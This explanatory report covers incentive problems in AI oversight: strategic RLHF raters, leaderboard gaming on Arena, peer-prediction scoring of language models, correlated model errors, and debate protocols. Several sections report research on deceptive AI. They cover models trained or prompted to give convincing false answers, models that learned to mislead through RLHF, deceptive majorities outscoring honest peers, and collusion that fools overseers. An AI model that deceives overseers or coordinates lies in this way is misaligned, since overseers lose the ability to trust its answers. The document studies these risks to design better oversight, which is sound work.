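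A single liar can do serious damage even in a large panel. Kleine Buening and colleagues examine a recent method that maximises a cautious estimate of the average payoff. In a case they designed to be as bad as possible, one strategic rater brings that average close to zero even though nearly the highest possible value was achievable, and collecting more comparisons does not help. The rater pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, so no honest rater's answers offset hers. A typical liar would probably do much less harm.

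Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons into one reward model, also gives raters a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary RLHF implicitly works like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Under that rule, a voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

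### What exactness would cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any exactly strategy-proof RLHF method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average payoff, where k is the number of raters, even with unlimited data. They treat each thing the model could do as a candidate in an election and apply the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategy-proof method must either follow one rater or choose between two fixed options.

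Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite style that is worth 1 to her and nothing to the other nine, while a compromise style is worth 0.99 to everybody. The compromise gives an average payoff of 0.99, but a method that follows one rater gives 0.1, or 0.01 if there are 100 raters. A method that chooses between two fixed styles can do even worse, because there may be no rater who likes either.

Exact incentive compatibility therefore requires a greater sacrifice as the panel grows. Other researchers have designed payments that make truthful ratings optimal for raters, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications. They instead accept that raters can gain slightly by misreporting.

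### A median, and how its ε depends on the data

Their method uses medians because exaggerated ratings have little effect on a median. Suppose five raters want a chatbot's formality set to 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 on a ten-point scale. The average and the median are both 5. If the rater who wants 6 says 10, the average rises to 5.8, close to what she wants, but the median stays at 5. She can move the median only by asking for less than 5, which makes the result worse for her.

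The algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights from her comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then works out how bad each possible policy could be within those margins and chooses the policy with the best worst case. The median would be exactly strategy-proof if the developer knew the reported weights perfectly. Estimation errors can change whose weight is the median, which leaves some room to gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, that gain is at most

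C · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant and κ measures how poorly a rater's comparisons cover the policies the algorithm could choose. The comparisons have to cover bad policies as well as good ones, because a lie could lead to any of them. A rater cannot change κ, since the developer picks the pairs.

Quadrupling n, the number of comparisons each rater makes, halves the bound. Adding raters does not lower it because, unlike strategy-proofness in the large, the bound holds whatever the other raters report. With ten features and δ = 0.05, going from 10 raters to 1,000 raises it by about 14%.

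Having more raters helps the median approximate the average, which the developer wants to maximise. The bound on the loss in average payoff has two parts. With k raters who each make n comparisons, the first part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, but the second grows in proportion to k/√n. To keep the second part from growing, a developer with ten times as many raters needs about 100 times as many comparisons from each, or 1,000 times as many in total. Because the bound is an upper limit on the loss, the real requirement may be lower.

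The guarantee also holds only if the developer can adjust each feature independently, for example by making the model funnier without making it less cautious. The earlier example with answers A and B doesn't meet this condition. Developers often face such trade-offs, as when they want a model to answer questions fully but not to help with anything dangerous. Another problem is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel. If 51 raters slightly dislike a feature and 49 badly need it, the median matches the preference of the 51, and the average payoff may be far below the best possible.

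### Raters who would rather not look

So far, every rater has known what she prefers and answered without effort. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model annotators who choose how much effort to put in as well as whether to be truthful. They want a mechanism that rules out equilibria in which annotators give uninformed answers, satisfies a form of Bayes-Nash truthfulness, and performs well on a measure of effort. They propose Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove meets all three criteria.

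The two models can imply opposite remedies. Giving each rater little influence, as in a large vote, weakens both her reason to lie and her reason to rate carefully. In the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, answering by coin toss is treated like any other misreport and saves the rater no effort. If it saved her effort worth c, she would do it whenever careless answers lowered her payoff by less than c. A small ε therefore does not guarantee careful ratings if it is calculated without counting effort.

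### A close contest on a public leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known public vote on AI models. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 users had cast more than 10 million votes and the platform's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. Arena earns this money by selling detailed results to AI developers and other firms, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks.

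Suppose two models have been compared directly 3,000 times, and one leads with 50.5% of the votes, or 1,515 to 1,485. If the ranking used only these comparisons, 31 extra votes for the other model would reverse the order, however many votes the platform had collected in total. The lead is also weak evidence that the first model is better, since the margin between two equally good models would typically be about 55 votes by chance.

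On Arena's scale, winning 50.5% of contests corresponds to a lead of about 3.5 points. Leads of this size are common at the top. On 23 November 2026, the top two models had 1,527 and 1,520 points, and only two points separated seventh place from tenth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 had reported a gap of four points between the top two a week earlier and two points in September, when it gave margins of error of five points for the leader and four for the runner-up.

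Arena's scores draw on all of a model's contests, but this does not make the top places secure. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they could delete and still change the leader. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. This method can miss a fragile ranking, but any change it finds is real.

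| Ranking | Judges | Deletions that changed the leader | Share of all votes or games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
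| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena were upsets in which one of the top two models (both versions of GPT-4) lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. In the Bradley-Terry model, such a loss counts as stronger evidence than a loss to an equal. Huang and colleagues also tried rankings that account for margins of error and found cases in which deleting a few votes meant a model was no longer the sole leader.

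MT-bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, but it also compared only six models, which probably left wider gaps between them.

Deleting the most influential votes after the fact is easier than casting false ones in advance, so these numbers do not measure how many false votes an attacker would need. Huang and colleagues cite a closer estimate from Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Careless voting can also distort the ranking. In a case study by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

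Anonymity is Arena's first defence against dishonest voting. Users may vote as often as they like, but Arena counts only votes cast before they learn which models they are judging. A dishonest voter therefore has to recognise a model from its answers, which researchers have shown is possible. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena's developers on further defences, described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. The platform already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for suspicious users, and it began to add logins and tests that distinguish people from programs. The researchers calculate that these measures make an attack much more expensive, but the measures don't reduce the reward for a successful one.

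### Companies that test many models and publish the best

A company can also improve its ranking without casting any votes, by choosing which of its models to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and see the scores before deciding what to publish. Among the models tested this way from January to March 2025, the paper traced 27 to Meta and 10 to Google. According to its conference version, one company tested 27 variants before publishing a model that took second place.

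Testing many variants helps because their scores vary with both quality and luck. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies' scores was ordinary noise, because their margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. It probably was, but this does not answer the criticism, since a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

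How much it benefits is harder to say. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed scores vary. In the platform's own simulation, which used identical copies, choosing the best of 50 after 3,000 votes gained about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. Even an 11-point gain would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fourth on 23 November 2026.

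Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if every company has the same chance to use it this way. Arena said they all did, subject to its capacity, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, did publish a policy that month describing private tests of unreleased models. But in its reply, Arena promised that a future version would state explicitly that companies could test several variants, so some companies may not have known they could. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

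Extra variants also give a company more user prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to live votes.

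Both sides have a stake in the result. Several of the critics disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena now earns its money from AI developers.

The platform has since adopted part of the remedy. Under Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Those new votes gradually remove the benefit of luck. But the policy still allows companies to test several variants and keep the results private, as does another version of it, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit each company to a set number of variants at a time, perhaps three.

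*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that leaderboards that rely on the Bradley-Terry model remain vulnerable even when they are run impartially and in good faith.

### Duplicate entries and a rule that removes most of their value

A company can gain by entering near-copies of its models, even if it enters them all publicly. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters nine copies of its model instead, it has nine of the 18 entries and a 50% chance.

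An extra copy also changes the competition, because every other model is now compared with it. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. If a model has a real but uncertain chance of winning, and there are enough models and enough votes, its maker gains by entering another copy. They also ran simulations that treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. In these simulations, some models rose seven or more places after their makers added a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes for each pair of models.

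Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its maker ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, which by chance score 1,069 and 1,052. Its best score would normally be 1,069. Under the new rule, it is still 1,069 if the company ranked the higher-scoring copy first, but 1,052 if it did not. The company cannot know in advance which copy will score higher, so it can expect the same score as with a single entry. The platform does not need to detect copies, which a company could disguise with small changes.

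Under this rule, with s votes per pair, a company can gain at most an amount proportional to 1/√s by doing anything other than entering each of its models once. As with the median of raters, ε shrinks with more comparisons, and adding companies is not a substitute for them.

But the rule also requires companies to rank their own models, and they may misreport that ranking too. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and only the open one has a chance of leading its category. If the company ranks them truthfully, an unlucky score for the closed model would pull down the open one, so it does better to rank the open model first. Hays and colleagues show that this incentive disappears as votes accumulate, but by then copies help little anyway. In one variant of the rule, the platform ignores a company's ranking wherever the votes clearly contradict it. Another applies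 the limit separately within each category, which restores the incentive to rank truthfully.

### When a larger crowd dilutes a lie

More votes protect a ranking well when one model is clearly better. A model that wins 55% of its contests with a rival leads by about 300 votes after 3,000 contests and 3,000 votes after 30,000, so an attacker needs ten times as many false votes to erase the lead. If the two are equally good, the lead is typically about 55 votes after 3,000 contests and only 173 after 30,000. Votes are also spread across many pairs of models. Arena has millions of votes in total, but Hays and colleagues put the usual number at tens to hundreds per pair.

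As with copies of one model that vote together, adding raters does not help if the share of liars grows too, but the method of combining the reports still matters. Suppose a fifth of the raters act together. With an average, they can move the result as far as the rating scale allows. With a median, they can move it at most from the middle of the honest reports to a point that about 62% of those reports fall below, or to one that about 62% fall above. A group with more than half of the reports controls the median completely.

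A leaderboard could also reduce the reward for a tiny lead by declaring a tie whenever the margins of error overlap. IT之家 already reads the rankings this way, but Arena did not allow ties when Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2026. Ties would remove the incentive to cheat for models well inside the margin, where users lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong model but a company may gain a lot from being first. Some incentive would remain near the edge of the margin, because a few votes could still decide whether two margins overlap.

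## Scoring AI models by how well their answers predict one another's

A vote on a leaderboard is useful only if the voter can tell which answer is better. When a model knows much more than the people rating it, a convincing false answer may win. Peer prediction tries to avoid this problem by scoring each report on how well it helps predict other participants' reports, so nobody has to know the right answer. Economists developed it to get honest answers from crowds of online workers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts it to test and train language models, and proves a guarantee like those for large markets.

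### From guessing other people's answers to a score

In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, though the obvious answer is 3. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. A judge who doesn't know the answer could therefore ask everyone to predict the others' answers and trust whoever predicts best.

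This scoring method works only if participants are honest. Suppose the judge rewards participants for predicting others' answers and for giving answers that are hard to predict. A participant can then predict honestly but answer the question at random, which makes her answer impossible to predict.

The version that Qiu and colleagues use therefore asks participants only for their answers and leaves the predicting to a separate model, called the expert. In each round, one participant is the source and another is the target. The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, then reads the source's answer and makes a new estimate. The source's score is

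log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Each participant acts as source with every other participant as target, and each expert judges every pair. The expert earns the sum of its two log-probabilities, a reward that is highest on average when it reports the probabilities it believes. Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then measure how much probability it gives to each word of the target's new answer. In one example about the law of evidence, a participant, Eve, gives an absurd answer involving mind-reading. The log-probability of another participant's answer is −309.0 before the expert reads Eve's answer and −325.4 afterwards, so Eve loses 16.4 points.

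Suppose two models answer yes or no to whether a program has a bug. Each believes there is a bug half of the time, and their honest answers agree 80% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert assigns a probability of 0.5 to each answer the target could give. After seeing it, the expert assigns a probability of 0.8 to the target giving the same answer. The source then earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the target agrees and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it disagrees.

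An honest source scores 0.19 on average, one that always reports the opposite of what it believes scores −0.64, and one that always says "yes" scores −0.22. Because the target is honest, lying lowers the source's score, even though the expert knows nothing about programming.

The basic algorithm in the paper also includes rounds where one participant is both source and target. The proof leaves these rounds out, and a designer should too. An answer predicts itself perfectly, so such a round gives the highest score to the answer the expert least expects. If the expert thinks "yes" is 90% likely, a participant scores 0.11 for saying "yes" and 2.30 for saying "no". In the legal example, 24.3 of one participant's 33.8 points come from predicting her own answer.

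### Honesty is one equilibrium among several

Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. Under this assumption, no participant can gain by misreporting if everyone else is honest, so honesty is an exact equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff.

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An honest source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. A source can reduce this information by changing its answer but cannot increase it.

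The theorem doesn't rule out dishonest equilibria that score as well as honesty. If both models in the bug example always report the opposite of what they believe, they still agree 80% of the time, so each scores 0.19. If only one of them becomes honest, its score drops to −0.64. Another equilibrium is for every participant to always say "yes". The expert then predicts every answer perfectly, so a source scores zero even if it changes its answer. Participants score lower in this equilibrium.

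*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen et al.) proves that models that learn as they play a related scheme settle on a truthful equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues have no such result for their scheme.

According to Theorem 1, honesty gives every agent its highest equilibrium payoff, but the proof covers only participants. Experts score higher when answers are predictable. In the bug example, an honest expert averages −1.19 per round when the participants are honest and zero when they always say "yes". The slides suggest rotating all three roles among the same models. A model that spent equal time as source and expert would then average −0.50 if everyone were honest and zero if everyone always said "yes". Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up a property called welfare dominance when they simplified the payments in Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu's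 mechanism, which was their starting point.

Another weakness is that a model gets no reward for reporting something only it knows if that information has no bearing on the other models' answers, because it can't help predict them. An overseer may want this kind of information, such as a skill that a model has hidden from everyone. The slides propose making the group large and diverse, so that no model can be sure it is the only one that knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but describe both uses as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

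### How many participants the guarantee needs

Models trained on different data will not share exactly the same beliefs, so Theorem 2 replaces that assumption. Each participant's and each expert's beliefs are now independent draws from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, honesty is an ε-equilibrium if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

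Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how much one participant's answer can change the log-probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. If I₀ = 2, one answer can make another up to about seven times as likely, and if L₀ = 3, two agents' probabilities can differ by up to a factor of 20.

In peer prediction, having many participants makes it likely that their average beliefs are close to those of the wider population, so a model gains little by tailoring its answers to the quirks of particular peers or experts. This differs from the effect of a large population in an auction or election, where extra participants dilute each one's influence.

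With I₀ + L₀ = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a multiple-choice question with four options needs about 3,900 participants and 3,900 experts. Free text of up to 1,024 characters needs about 4 million of each because it allows so many more possible answers. Even that is probably too low, since Eve's answer changed the log-probability of another answer by 16.4, well above an I₀ of 2.

The proof suggests that these figures are too small even for the chosen constants. Where it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from its expected value, the requirement contains ε² but the theorem has ε. Bounds of this kind normally depend on ε², as in the earlier cases where halving the gain took four times as many voters or comparisons. With ε² in both places, the multiple-choice question would need about 51,000 participants and as many experts.

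An ε of 0.1 isn't especially strict, either. An honest model in the bug example earned only 0.19 per round, so a gain of 0.1 would raise its payoff by about half.

The experiments used at most 16 participants, usually with a single expert. With 16 participants and 16 experts, the theorem's upper limit on gains is about 22. But if I₀ is at most 5, scores must lie between −5 and 5, so no one could gain more than 10 anyway, and the guarantee rules out nothing at this size.

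Running the scheme at the required size would also be impractical without some shortcut. The number of rounds per question is the number of experts times the square of the number of participants, or about 59 billion with 3,900 of each. Qiu and colleagues needed 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor to score about 37,000 questions with two participants and one expert. At that speed, the 59 billion rounds for one question would take at least 8 million hours. The theorem shows that the gain from misreporting can shrink as the population grows, but evidence that it is small for a handful of models has to come from experiments.

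### Training a deceptive model to be truthful again

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to undo the damage by training it on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model had answered 50.8% of the test questions correctly.

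| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after 6,400 steps of peer prediction training | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The paper describes this as recovering most of the drop, although it is only a little over half. That is still impressive for such a small expert. For comparison, Qiu and colleagues built training pairs from a model judge's ratings of each answer's quality. Peer prediction worked better, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

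The experiment shows that the scores favoured truthful answers within a fixed collection. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method withstands optimisation pressure, but their test was much easier than that. They chose all 120,000 pairs of answers before this training began, so the model could not try new kinds of answer and learn which ones earned undeserved points.

### Spotting deception with a weaker model

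Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. They told some copies of a model to be honest and others to give false but extremely convincing answers. The scores separated the two groups better as the number of participants rose from 2 to 16. A model judge's grades were worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

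Surprisingly, peer prediction generally became more resistant to deception as this gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who has to predict what a defendant will say after hearing from an informant. A juror who can't solve the case alone relies much more on the testimony than one who can, so an honest informant helps more and a dishonest one does more harm, which increases the difference between their scores.

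The pattern also appeared when participants came from several model families, and when a model had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF rather than from instructions. The scores therefore reflected more than a particular prompt or the similarity between copies of one model.

Another test, with less tidy results, paired an honest and a deceptive version of the same model and counted how often the honest one scored higher. The choice of expert mattered more than its size in this test. With Qwen2.5-7B as the expert, the honest version scored higher 74% of the time, averaged over six participant models. The rate was 70% with the much smaller SmolLM-360M, 62% with Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Qwen2.5-7B, and 58% with Qwen2.5-3B.

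Adding experts helped, but mainly when Qiu and colleagues gave more weight to the smaller ones. With other weights, adding experts sometimes made the results worse. In Theorem 2, all experts have equal weight.

### Where the scores fail to track the truth

Honest answers can still be wrong, so an overseer also needs to know whether high scores go to correct answers. The average score clearly correlated with accuracy in biology (0.82), mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75). The correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and was −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

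*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used a similar signal to train models without answer keys and also improved their accuracy, but tested only mathematical reasoning. Overseers need peer prediction less in mathematics than in most other areas, because they can check many answers directly.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores of individual answers correlated with their correctness, using experts and judges of different sizes. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

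| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even when the score works well. This explains small positive correlations but not negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The largest judge did better than any of the peer prediction experts.

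A designer therefore has to choose the expert carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. But this assumes that an expert that does well on questions people can check will also do well on questions they can't. The large differences between subjects give reason to doubt that assumption.

### When half of the group is deceptive

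Theorems 1 and 2 protect only against a participant who lies alone. To see what happens when several lie, Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one, two or three deceptive copies in each group.

With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the three honest ones. When two or three of the four were deceptive, they scored better than the honest ones, so training on these scores would have rewarded deception. If the participants are copies of one model, as in the earlier example of a voting bloc, they may all become deceptive at once.

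With the smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest participants still scored higher when half of the group was deceptive, and the results were mixed only when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also changed one participant's behaviour while keeping the others' fixed, to test directly whether that participant could gain by lying. With the small expert, the participant scored higher overall when it was honest in all three groups, even when most of the others were deceptive.

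This result is better than the theory guarantees, since the theory allows an equilibrium in which everyone lies. But the deceptive participants had not agreed on what to say. In the bug example, two models that both reversed their answers were as easy to predict from each other as two honest ones. Models that each make up their own falsehood are probably harder to predict from one another, so a group that coordinated its lies would be a tougher test. The comparison also involves only two experts, and Mistral-7B was among the weaker ones in the paired tests, so it can't show that a small expert is generally safe against a deceptive majority.

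### Asking whether two answers have the same source

An earlier method offers a stronger guarantee against some lies. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) show an overseer model two responses, such as summaries or translations, and ask whether they came from the same original text. The score is the share of same-source pairs the overseer recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus one. An overseer that recognises 85% of the same-source pairs and rejects 80% of the shuffled pairs scores 0.65, while one that guesses at random scores zero on average.

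This score estimates a form of mutual information, so a participant that distorts its response can only lower it. Robertson and Koyejo prove that reporting truthfully is a best strategy whatever the other participants do, a stronger result than Theorem 1's equilibrium. But their proof covers only participants that change their own response without coordinating. Two summarisers could both put the document's serial number at the top, which would make their summaries easy to match but no more useful. Robertson and Koyejo warn that the guarantee can fail when participants add shared but unhelpful material like this.

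They also explain why they avoid the logarithms that Qiu and colleagues use. With 100 pairs of responses and no assumptions about how they are distributed, no method can reliably certify more than about 13 units of log-based information, however much there really is. Certifying each extra unit takes about 65% more pairs. The measure they use instead has a maximum of 1 and doesn't have this problem. Qiu and colleagues avoid the limit by relying on the expert's probabilities, so the accuracy of their scores depends on the accuracy of those probabilities.

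Robertson and Koyejo altered responses to fool the overseer, then measured how often it scored a pair of faithful responses above a pair containing a problematic one. Their method did so 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 54% to 67% for model judges that rated quality. Chance is 50%. The same models can do both jobs, so the advantage comes from changing the question they are asked.

### Models that make the same mistakes

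Both methods reward answers that share information, even when the models share it because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they agree 68% of the time, and each earns about 0.07 per round from the other under Qiu and colleagues' formula. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and each earns 0.69, about ten times as much for the same accuracy. A company could exploit this by entering two near-copies of one model, as it could on a leaderboard.

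AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did accurate models, even those with nothing obvious in common. When both were wrong, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

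Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to them, after controlling for accuracy.

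These findings weaken Theorem 2's assumption that beliefs are independent draws. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gives a way to estimate how much it matters. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average is about as reliable as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were worth 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made similar measurements with newer models.

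| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Limit if similar judges joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Six frontier and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

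These studies measured errors, while Theorem 2 concerns beliefs about how participants will answer, so their figures don't apply to it exactly. But models that learn the same mistakes from similar training probably have similar beliefs too. If so, adding more of today's models would not provide the thousands of independent participants that the theorem requires.

Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07, which gives some support to Qiu and colleagues' call for diversity. But the majority vote of the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate (93.3%) than that of the mixed group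 of 11 (91.5%), so an overseer may have to give up some accuracy to get more independent errors.

For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one model was right. The best single model was right on 90.5%, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%. Models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Peer prediction is supposed to find the right answer in such cases, as it could in the rolling-circle problem. This works only if the expert recognises that a model answering 4 understands the problem and that the others will probably answer 3. Otherwise, it may penalise the only correct model for disagreeing, as Mistral-7B penalised the honest participants when half of the group was deceptive.

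## Oversight with few participants: debate, paid advice and exact reward schemes

Many oversight protocols involve only two or three AI systems. One model may answer a question while another looks for mistakes, or a company may ask a few AI advisers for a plan and pay them later according to the result. There are too few other reports to dilute a false one, so the designer has to write rules that make the gain from misreporting small or zero.

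### Lies that neither debater can find

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to oversee models with more knowledge than they have. One model breaks its answer into subclaims, and an opponent challenges one as false. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human judge to check.

The opponent may not be able to find the false subclaim. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the claim and see that it is false. But the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find out which of these claims is false, so the honest debater has to guess in every round and will almost always lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth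 Barnes described it in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

One way around this problem is a protocol that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls debate with cross-examination. One model states the probability of each next step in a computation, and its opponent either accepts the figure or stops the debate and challenges it. A verifier then settles that single dispute. However, the first model has to write out its entire argument, which may be extremely long.

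### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the argument short by giving the opponent an easier job. The first model, the prover, breaks down the question. The second, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator's probability favours its answer.
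2. The prover says whether that probability was too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out which answer it implies.
4. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, the prover gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
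5. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimator's error is only 0.1. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover earns very little because it cannot point to a large error.

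### How errors build up over the rounds

The estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Suppose 60 of 90 studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that a majority do. If 15 of the 60 turned out to be flawed, the claim would be false. The estimator could therefore make the claim look certainly false while giving each study only a 25% chance of being flawed.

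Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a breakdown ρ-stable if an error of at most x in each subclaim's probability changes the answer with probability at most ρx. In the drug example, ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the proof fails.

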